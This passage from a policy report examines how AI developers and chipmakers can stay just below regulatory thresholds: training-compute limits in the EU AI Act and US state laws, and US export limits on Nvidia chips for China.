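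SB 243 lets people bring civil claims, so private lawsuits are likely to test which chatbots count as companions under the California law. Before the bill became law, Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* predicted that plaintiffs would argue that any chatbot that has humanlike features or sustains a relationship with users was a companion. The firm thought the risk greatest for bots whose functions are not strictly limited to customer service, operations or technical support.

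### What made a label fail

Uber's and Whoop's marketing contradicted the lighter categories they claimed, but it didn't decide either case alone. Uber called its cars self-driving while telling the DMV that they weren't autonomous, and Whoop sold a "medical-grade" band as a wellness product. Tesla's marketing contradicted its legal category at least as badly, but Tesla kept the category by changing the wording of its marketing.

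Uber and Whoop lost because regulators relied on facts that relabeling couldn't change. For Uber, that was the purpose of the car's technology, and for Whoop, it was the number its band produced. Whoop's position recovered once the FDA stopped treating that number as decisive.

Evidence of how customers use a product has mattered less. The FDA cited such evidence against Whoop to support a conclusion it had already reached from the design. To use this evidence, regulators would also have to find out how people use a product, which was easier with Whoop's customers than with people who confide privately in a chatbot.

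No accident moved any of these products into a heavier category. The Arizona crash came after Uber had already lost its argument in California. In March 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026), NHTSA stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas that centers on a fatal crash in poor visibility. The investigation could lead to a recall, but FSD would still be Level 2. Injuries may matter more for companion chatbots. A family suing over a harmed child would have a reason to challenge an operator's claim that its bot was only a game character, and could ask a court to make the operator hand over the conversation logs.

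## Training-compute thresholds and how a model can stay below them

Renaming a model doesn't change how many operations went into training it. A developer can escape a compute threshold only by building the model differently or counting the operations differently. Several techniques produce a capable model with less training, and parts of the counting rules are open to interpretation.

### The thresholds in the EU and three US states

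Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those "with systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

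A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines leave the burden of proof with the provider, which must carry out its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. It can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A provider that stays below 10^25 operations therefore probably avoids the duties, though this isn't certain.

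The US thresholds are ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (the American term for a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards the model for successful outputs.

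New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a broader version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendment removed a condition that a model's computing had to cost more than $100 million, as well as the law's coverage of smaller models distilled from a frontier model. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though the Illinois audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's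 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states reserve the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Nobody can rebut a state threshold, because it is part of the definition. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model and one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 is, however capable either one is. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

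A developer's description of its model might matter under the state laws' definition, which covers only models that are trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output". A company with a very large coding model could argue that it designed the model for code alone. That argument is weak if the model also writes decent essays, and weaker still in the EU, where the Commission considers what a model can competently do. For example, it would exclude a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech.

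### What goes into the count

The European Commission's general rule is that a provider counts all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The state laws list only the original run and the developer's later modifications, so a developer will presumably leave out any other computing.

| Computing spent on | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
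| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
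| Safety tests and other evaluations | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The Commission counts every operation equally. Training with less precise numbers, which chips can process faster, therefore doesn't lower the total.

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model has generated. The Commission counts the computing used to generate it, even for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 goes into the total. In a 2025 essay written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated that generating synthetic data for the language model phi-4 took about a quarter as much computing as its pre-training (the main run, on a huge body of text). Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. At the same ratio, a model with a main run of 9 × 10^24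 operations would cross the EU threshold.

The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because a provider may not be able to tell it from other public text. Read literally, the exclusion would let a developer take its own synthetic data out of the count by publishing it. Publishing would also give its rivals expensive training material, which is probably enough to deter most developers.

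A *reward model* grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning, so its quality limits what the other model can learn. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers gave reward models and a "universal verifier" much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can involve generating millions of answers, and none of that computing counts toward the EU's training-compute thresholds.

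The Commission excludes failed experiments because they improve a model only through the lessons people learn from them. It doesn't address the crashed runs that Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about. Steps lost in a crash contributed nothing to the finished model, so they probably don't count under the general rule. In the states, a developer would have to decide whether the lost steps were part of the "original training run".

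It is less clear how the thresholds apply to models that keep learning after release. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and adds 5 × 10^23 every month. The total passes 10^25 in the ninth month. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main run as development of the same model, so a new version number doesn't restart the count. But the recital that explains the threshold refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment", so the provider could argue that the monthly updates don't count. Under the state laws, the provider could argue that no single update was a "material" modification.

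### When a second company does the extra training

The Commission treats a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of extra data takes more computing on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications in 2025 were large enough to meet the threshold.

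This rule appears to leave a gap just above the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The original developer never crossed the threshold, and the second company used only 22 percent of the original amount, less than the one-third that would make it a provider. On the face of the guidelines, neither has to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, however, and the Commission would add the two amounts together if the second company was acting on the first one's behalf.

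California and New York may have a similar gap. Their laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to another company's model, which was trained with 8 × 10^25, has made a model above the threshold without using that much computing itself. Illinois words its definition a little differently and may cover this company. Cooley advises businesses that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

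### Four ways to get more capability from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques for staying below a threshold and estimates how much training compute each one saves. Its analysis of U.S. law covers President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the paper's legal conclusions about it no longer apply, but the estimates of compute saved don't depend on the order.

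Lawmakers have largely dealt with *fine-tuning* as a way to stay below a threshold. Biden's order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, added 2 × 10^25 of general training and called the addition fine-tuning. The EU and the three states now add fine-tuning compute to the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that counting all fine-tuning went too far, since it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and is extremely common, and proposed counting it only above 15 percent of the original compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

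They derived that figure from a *scaling law*, an observed regularity in how models improve with more compute. A model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls roughly in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. They took a 2 percent drop in loss as the smallest improvement that clearly stands out from random variation. The compute must then grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

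or 14.4 percent, which they rounded up.

This rule would miss some of the most effective training now in use. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of difficult science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. But if the compute estimate is roughly right, counting all fine-tuning doesn't help much either. A base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, plus 10 percent more for reasoning, would total 9.9 × 10^25, still below the state threshold.

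*Reusing an existing model* saves much more compute. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the output of a larger "teacher", and the student learns faster than it would from ordinary text. Kickstarting is a similar technique in which the student may surpass its teacher. Reincarnation uses earlier reinforcement-learning systems to train a new one quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that all three can cut compute by a factor of up to about ten.

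The evidence for a tenfold reduction in compute is uneven. Kickstarted systems matched ones trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and reincarnated ones needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier system but only two to five times less to surpass it. Those results come from reinforcement-learning agents, and large language models may behave differently. For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a language model that took a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but a student that takes less compute isn't necessarily as good as its teacher. Among the models of equal performance they compare, the best distilled ones needed 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. A developer willing to lose a little quality can reduce compute far more. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of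 the training compute.

In the EU, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total, but the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data does. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law would have treated a model that a developer distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The March amendment deleted that provision, and neither California nor Illinois has one.

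Pistillo and Villalobos also consider a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. In the three states, the company would still be a frontier developer because it trained a frontier model, and large frontier developers must assess the risks of using their models internally. But it would owe no transparency report on the student, and California and Illinois only encourage companies to report safety incidents involving models like it. In the EU, the duties can begin during training, but they fall on a model's provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops the model and puts it on the market. A developer that never releases its teacher could therefore argue that the teacher has no provider. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it offers others.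 Training the student could be such a process, but a developer would contest that.

Many companies distill models for reasons unrelated to the law, because smaller models answer faster and cost less to run. Meta trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models by distilling them from a larger one called Behemoth, and Epoch AI describes the practice as increasingly standard among leading developers.

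In *model expansion*, a developer takes a small trained model, adds untrained parameters and trains the enlarged version, which learns faster because part of it has already been trained. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected report compute savings of 20 to 76 percent. Savings were 22.5 percent for a medium-sized version of GPT-2 and 44.7 percent for BERT, both old and small language models, and the highest figure comes from an image model. It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a run a million times larger. The EU counts the operations used to train the smaller model, and the state laws probably do too. Including them adds very little to the count, because in one of the experiments the smaller model accounted for only about 1 percent of the total.

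*Heavier inference* shifts computation from training to use. A model trained with 10^24 operations would ordinarily use about 10^11 on a request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that if it uses 10^14 instead, for instance by drafting many answers and choosing the best, it can perform like a model trained with 10^26. Gains mostly level off after that, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Neither the EU nor the states count inference compute.

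Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would often use inference to bypass a threshold, because it makes every answer expensive. That reasoning suits a chatbot with millions of users, but it applies poorly to someone who needs a single answer, such as a flaw in one company's software, and can pay for it. Tools also let a model do more than its training compute would suggest, for example by running code and searching the web.

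### One model under each set of rules

Suppose a developer wants a model that would take 2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch, twice the state threshold and twenty times the EU's. The table applies Pistillo and Villalobos's estimates to this model.

| How the developer builds it | Training compute | State laws (10^26) | EU (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2 × 10^26 | Over | Over |
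| Model expansion, 20 percent saved | 1.6 × 10^26 | Over | Over |
| Distillation, 60 percent saved | 8 × 10^25 | Under | Over |
| Model expansion, 76 percent saved | 4.8 × 10^25 | Under | Over |
| Model reuse, tenfold saving | 2 × 10^25 | Under | Over |
| Heavier inference, hundredfold saving | 2 × 10^24 | Under | Under |

A developer whose model would take 2 × 10^26 operations to train can escape the state laws by saving half the compute, because those laws cover only models above 10^26. Escaping the EU presumption, which applies above 10^25, requires saving 95 percent. The tenfold saving from reuse brings the model down to 2 × 10^25, which is a fifth of the state threshold but still twice the EU's. The EU total could be higher than the table shows, because the Commission would also count compute the teacher used to generate private training data. If that took another 10^25 operations, the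 total would be 3 × 10^25.

A tenfold saving would also bring under the EU threshold models that would otherwise take up to 10^26 operations to train, so the EU's only advantage here is its lower threshold. Developers might also combine techniques, though Pistillo and Villalobos don't show that the savings multiply.

They propose two ways to regulate models built by reusing other models. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, which resembles the provision New York deleted. Or they could apply a threshold ten times lower to models built through reuse (10^25 operations in the US and 10^24 in the EU). Either change would cover the model in the example if its teacher was large enough or its maker admitted to the distillation. If most large developers now distill, as Epoch AI reports, the lower threshold would become the normal one for them.

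### Whether a cheaper model is a weaker one

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defense of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is relatively hard to circumvent because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a less capable and therefore less dangerous model. Efficiency improvements do reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress across the field, not evasion.

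Heim and Koessler's argument holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". The techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe change the algorithm or use an already trained model. So a developer that stops training early to stay under 10^26 loses capability, as Heim and Koessler expect, but one that distills from a strong teacher may lose very little.

A developer that finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the compute also has a commercial reason not to use the saving to stay below the threshold, since it could use its full budget to train a better model. Epoch AI criticizes current thresholds but expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. If that's right, the strongest models will remain covered, and those that fall below the threshold will mostly be about as capable as the best models of a year or two earlier.

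How much it matters that a model can stay below a compute threshold depends on the purpose of the law. California's legislature wanted SB 53 to track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might someday pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A model that can give expert help with a biological weapon remains just as dangerous after newer models surpass it.

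Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a first filter to identify models worth examining. Tests of what those models can do would then determine the safeguards. Flagging a harmless model leads to some unnecessary testing, but missing a dangerous one is worse because nobody then examines it. That favors a low threshold with light initial duties. It also makes the tenfold saving a bigger problem than it would be if regulators had other ways of noticing a model.

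Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute toward a threshold. They argue that scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1 percent, and that measuring again after each round would be impractical. These were fair points in August 2024, but they are weaker now. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute spent on reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, against four to five times a year for pre-training. Reasoning training could soon use more compute than pre-training, in which case a count limited to pre-training would miss most of the total.

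Heim and Koessler make a stronger case about verification. A cloud company can confirm how many chips a developer used and for how long without learning anything about the model, so the developer would find it hard to understate the total. The cloud company would have more trouble determining whether a given week of computing went into the model, a reward model or a failed experiment.

### Too many models above the line, and some that may sit just below

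Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are aiming just below a threshold. Many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI's estimates include pre-training and post-training but exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, so a model listed at 9 × 10^24 in its database could be above 10^25 by the Commission's count. The Commission's 30 percent margin for error adds to the uncertainty. Outsiders also can't tell from a model's size whether a company kept it small to save money or to avoid the law. Pistillo and Villalobos illustrate the loopholes they describe with hypothetical models and don't name a developer that has used one to stay below a threshold.

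Using Epoch AI's database, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 operations as of December 30, 2024, and no known model above 10^26. Fewer than 20 organizations had made the models above 10^25. The EU's 10^25 threshold is supposed to identify the world's most advanced models, and about 20 was already a lot of models to fit that description.

The count has almost certainly risen since. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If that rate continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 are about 16 times as large as those at the end of 2024, and a model trained with 10^25 operations is far behind them. Cheaper chips and better methods also let smaller developers cross a fixed threshold. For that reason, Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to raise it, although improving efficiency is a reason to lower it.

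The EU can partly correct for a threshold that catches too many models. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a group that changes over time, so a provider whose model has fallen behind can contest the presumption, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also adjust the threshold. But if it raised the threshold tenfold to 10^26 to match the US states, a developer could train the model in the worked example with 2 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold in both the EU and those states.

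## Chips built to fall under export limits

Ways around a training-compute threshold for AI models are still mostly hypothetical, but chip designers have openly designed chips to fall under published export limits since 2022. The United States restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China, where Nvidia, the largest maker, wanted to keep selling. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the limits, and a company needs a license to export a chip above them. BIS long presumed that it would refuse licenses for China.

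### The A800 and the H800

BIS issued its first limits on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links carry exactly 600 GB/s.

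The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to avoid only one. It cut the links to 400 GB/s, left the processor unchanged and sold the result as the A800, which became public about a month after the rule. In March 2023 it did the same to the newer and much faster H100, cutting the links from 900 GB/s to 400 for the Chinese version, the H800.

Slower links matter because a large model has to be split across many chips, which constantly exchange results and sit idle while they wait for data. But good engineering can recover much of the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage data traffic. V3 was competitive with leading American models when it came out in December 2024. The H800's slower links reduced efficiency and took up a lot of programmers' time, but the chip kept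 its full basic computing speed.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 (for China) | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Performance density and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond. Its revised rule of October 17, 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, kept the processing score, now called *total processing performance* (TPP), but dropped the link-speed condition. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes that condition as the one Nvidia had designed its chips for China around. According to the agency's summary (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), the revised rule restricted chips that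 exceeded either the performance threshold or a new limit on *performance density*.

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100, which measures 814 square millimeters, into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of 3,956, below the 4,800 limit. But its density would still be 15,824 / 814 = 19.4, because its area would also be a quarter of the original.

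The rule has two tiers. Mondaq, a site that republishes law-firm articles, gives the figures for the upper one: a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, as the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily reported, covers chips with densities below 5.92 that have either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

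BIS said it wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The A800 and H800 are in the upper tier, and within a week the government told Nvidia that the restriction on them applied immediately.

Details of Nvidia's next Chinese chip, the H20, became public in early November, about three weeks after the rules were rewritten and before most of the changes had formally taken effect. Customers got the chip in quantity during 2024. Its TPP is 2,368, about 1 percent below the 2,400 line. It uses as large a piece of expensive silicon as the H100, so its density is only 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 line. To stay under both lines, Nvidia gave up 85 percent of the H100's computing speed, so this time buyers who wanted to train models lost a great deal.

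Buyers who wanted to *run* models had lost much less. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory for every word the model produces, so memory speed often determines how fast the model can answer. Neither version of the rule limited memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. BIS had also stopped counting link speed, so Nvidia could restore the links to 900 GB/s.

### Gaming cards and the data-center clause

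Under the 2023 rule, according to CSET, BIS considers not only a chip's performance and density but also whether it is "designed or marketed" for use in a data center. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes BIS as separating the most powerful data-center chips from a lighter tier, which includes some chips that reach the upper tier's figures but aren't for data centers.

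The clause exists because a good gaming card is also a good AI chip. Both do many simple calculations at once, and BIS had little interest in requiring licenses for gaming hardware. So a chip that isn't for data centers is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. At 4,800 or above, the exporter has to notify BIS in advance and may have to apply for a license. That is why the law firm Baker McKenzie can describe the rule as excluding certain high-end gaming chips while CSET says it covers high-performing ones.

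Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia stopped selling it in China and announced the RTX 4090 D in late December 2023, ten weeks after the US rewrote its export rules. The new card had about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700, but gamers lost little performance.

The 4090 D has twice the H20's TPP and a density well above 5.92. A data-center chip with the same figures would be in the upper tier. Gaming cards have disadvantages for AI, and the 4090 D has 24 gigabytes of memory to the H20's 96 and no fast direct links to other cards. But a determined buyer can work around some of these disadvantages, and Chinese workshops reportedly rebuilt RTX 4090s to fit in servers.

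"Designed or marketed" is a better test than a declaration of purpose, because a maker that designs a chip for data centers can't avoid the limits by advertising it to gamers. But the test still depends on evidence that the designer mostly controls. The problem is worse when an unfamiliar designer sends plans to a chip factory and says the chip is for something harmless.

BIS has since reversed the burden of proof for the factories, so what a designer calls an advanced logic chip now counts for little. Under a rule of January 2025, which Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) describes in a later notice, factories and packaging companies that export such a chip must presume that it belongs in the upper tier and is for data centers, unless they can show otherwise by one of the routes BIS allows. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports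 that in November 2026 the agency narrowed those routes for designers it hasn't approved or authorized.

### What happened to the H20 in 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. The requirement brought back the link-speed test that BIS had dropped in 2023 and added one for memory speed. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

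The government then changed its mind. Nvidia said in July that it expected to receive licenses, and the government granted them in August with an understanding that it would get 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, partly on security grounds, and Nvidia sold very few.

Nvidia also prepared another chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with slower memory that reportedly ran at 1,398 GB/s, against a limit of 1,400. Deliveries were due in September 2025, but that month the Cyberspace Administration of China reportedly told the country's large technology companies not to buy the chip.

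A compliant Nvidia chip appeared about a month after the limits of October 2022, about three weeks after those of October 2023, and about five months after the one of April 2025. These intervals slightly understate the limits' effect, because Nvidia's customers lost more performance with each new limit. The H20 was a much weaker training chip than the H800, and the RTX 6000D had about a third of the H20's memory speed.

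### What China can buy now

The Trump administration then stopped trying to limit China to chips like the H20. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

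The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Two examples in the rule are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The limits are just above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s.

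BIS limited case-by-case review to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, so Nvidia can't qualify by building a new chip that scores 20,999. The exporter must explain any changes to the chip's specifications since its launch and certify that it will ship no more than half as many units to China as to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples.

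Sales have been modest, largely because of Beijing. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August, but most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

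Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, hadn't approved large-scale imports. For chips of the H200's class, the US limit no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

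### Renting the chips in another country

Chinese companies could use unmodified American chips more easily by renting them. They couldn't just buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 a company headquartered in China has needed a license wherever it is located. ("D:5" is BIS's label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) But a Chinese company could use a Malaysian company's chips over the internet without anyone exporting anything to China.

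According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power remotely wasn't subject to its export regulations, and reaffirmed that position in 2014. Remote customers didn't have to relabel or redesign anything, and they could use full-strength chips while a buyer in China was limited to an H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed this gap on November 19. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the new name doesn't affect which chips it covers. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing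 power to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its operator needs a license. Operators that were already serving them have 90 days to get one.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 760 H200s, in one data center or several linked ones. At full speed, those chips could perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second. At half speed, they would need about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for a model, and more than eight years to reach the 10^26 in the US state laws. A Chinese developer that stays below the limit can therefore do useful work but can't train a leading model in a reasonable time. It might rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, but training one model across data centers without fast links is very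 difficult.

BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The same document formally rescinds an unenforced Biden-era rule that would have extended licensing worldwide and to some AI models.

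BIS exempted one use, "commercial recommender systems" such as those that social media companies and online retailers run. The exemption is sensible because a feed of short videos poses little military threat. However, the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and a company like ByteDance needs to do both. A data center would have to know what its customer is running before it could safely rely on the exemption. If relabeling becomes a problem under this rule, it will probably start with this exemption.

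According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A scandal partly explains the timing. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned days before the rule came out, after reports of affairs, including one with a Megaspeed associate whom US policymakers are scrutinizing as a possible Chinese government asset. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the associate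 helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

The scandal probably explains the timing of the rule better than its content. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but at 132 pages it is too long to have been written in a few days, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes it as long awaited. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. On November 30, the company said it would require the smaller cloud providers that resell its computing power to verify who their users are and where they are located (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

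### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Nvidia designed chips to fall under each export limit because billions of dollars in sales depended on it. A compute threshold for models only adds duties, and a developer that trains less to avoid them may end up with a worse product. Developers therefore have less reason to stay below a threshold than Nvidia had, and will probably try less hard to do so.

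On the other hand, a developer that did try to evade a compute threshold would be harder to catch than a chipmaker. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, but it can't measure training compute from a finished model. A buyer can also order more H20s to make up for their lower speed, but two models trained just below a threshold don't add up to one trained above it.

The chip record is more useful as evidence about what to measure. When BIS limited link speed, Nvidia cut it, and good programmers could largely do without it. The limit on computing speed did leave buyers with slower chips, but the H20 was still good at running trained models because BIS had not limited its memory. Thresholds for models similarly leave inference compute unlimited, so a developer who wanted to stay below one would first try using more inference compute.

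BIS can rewrite its limits without the usual notice and comment, but it still took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and the government took about eighteen months to restrict the H20. Only the legislature can change California's threshold for models, and it is unlikely to act faster.

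## Capability tests and who decides which models are covered

Nvidia could build a chip 1 percent below an export limit because the US government had published the limit and anyone with the chip could measure its performance. A model's abilities are harder to measure because someone has to choose the tasks, decide how much effort to put into drawing out those abilities, and pick the score that counts as dangerous. In the EU, the European Commission has the final say on these choices, subject to the courts. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, and in California the developer largely does.

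### High-impact capabilities in the EU

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, the Commission is to evaluate capabilities with technical tools such as benchmarks, but the article sets no required score because models are compared with the most advanced ones at the time.

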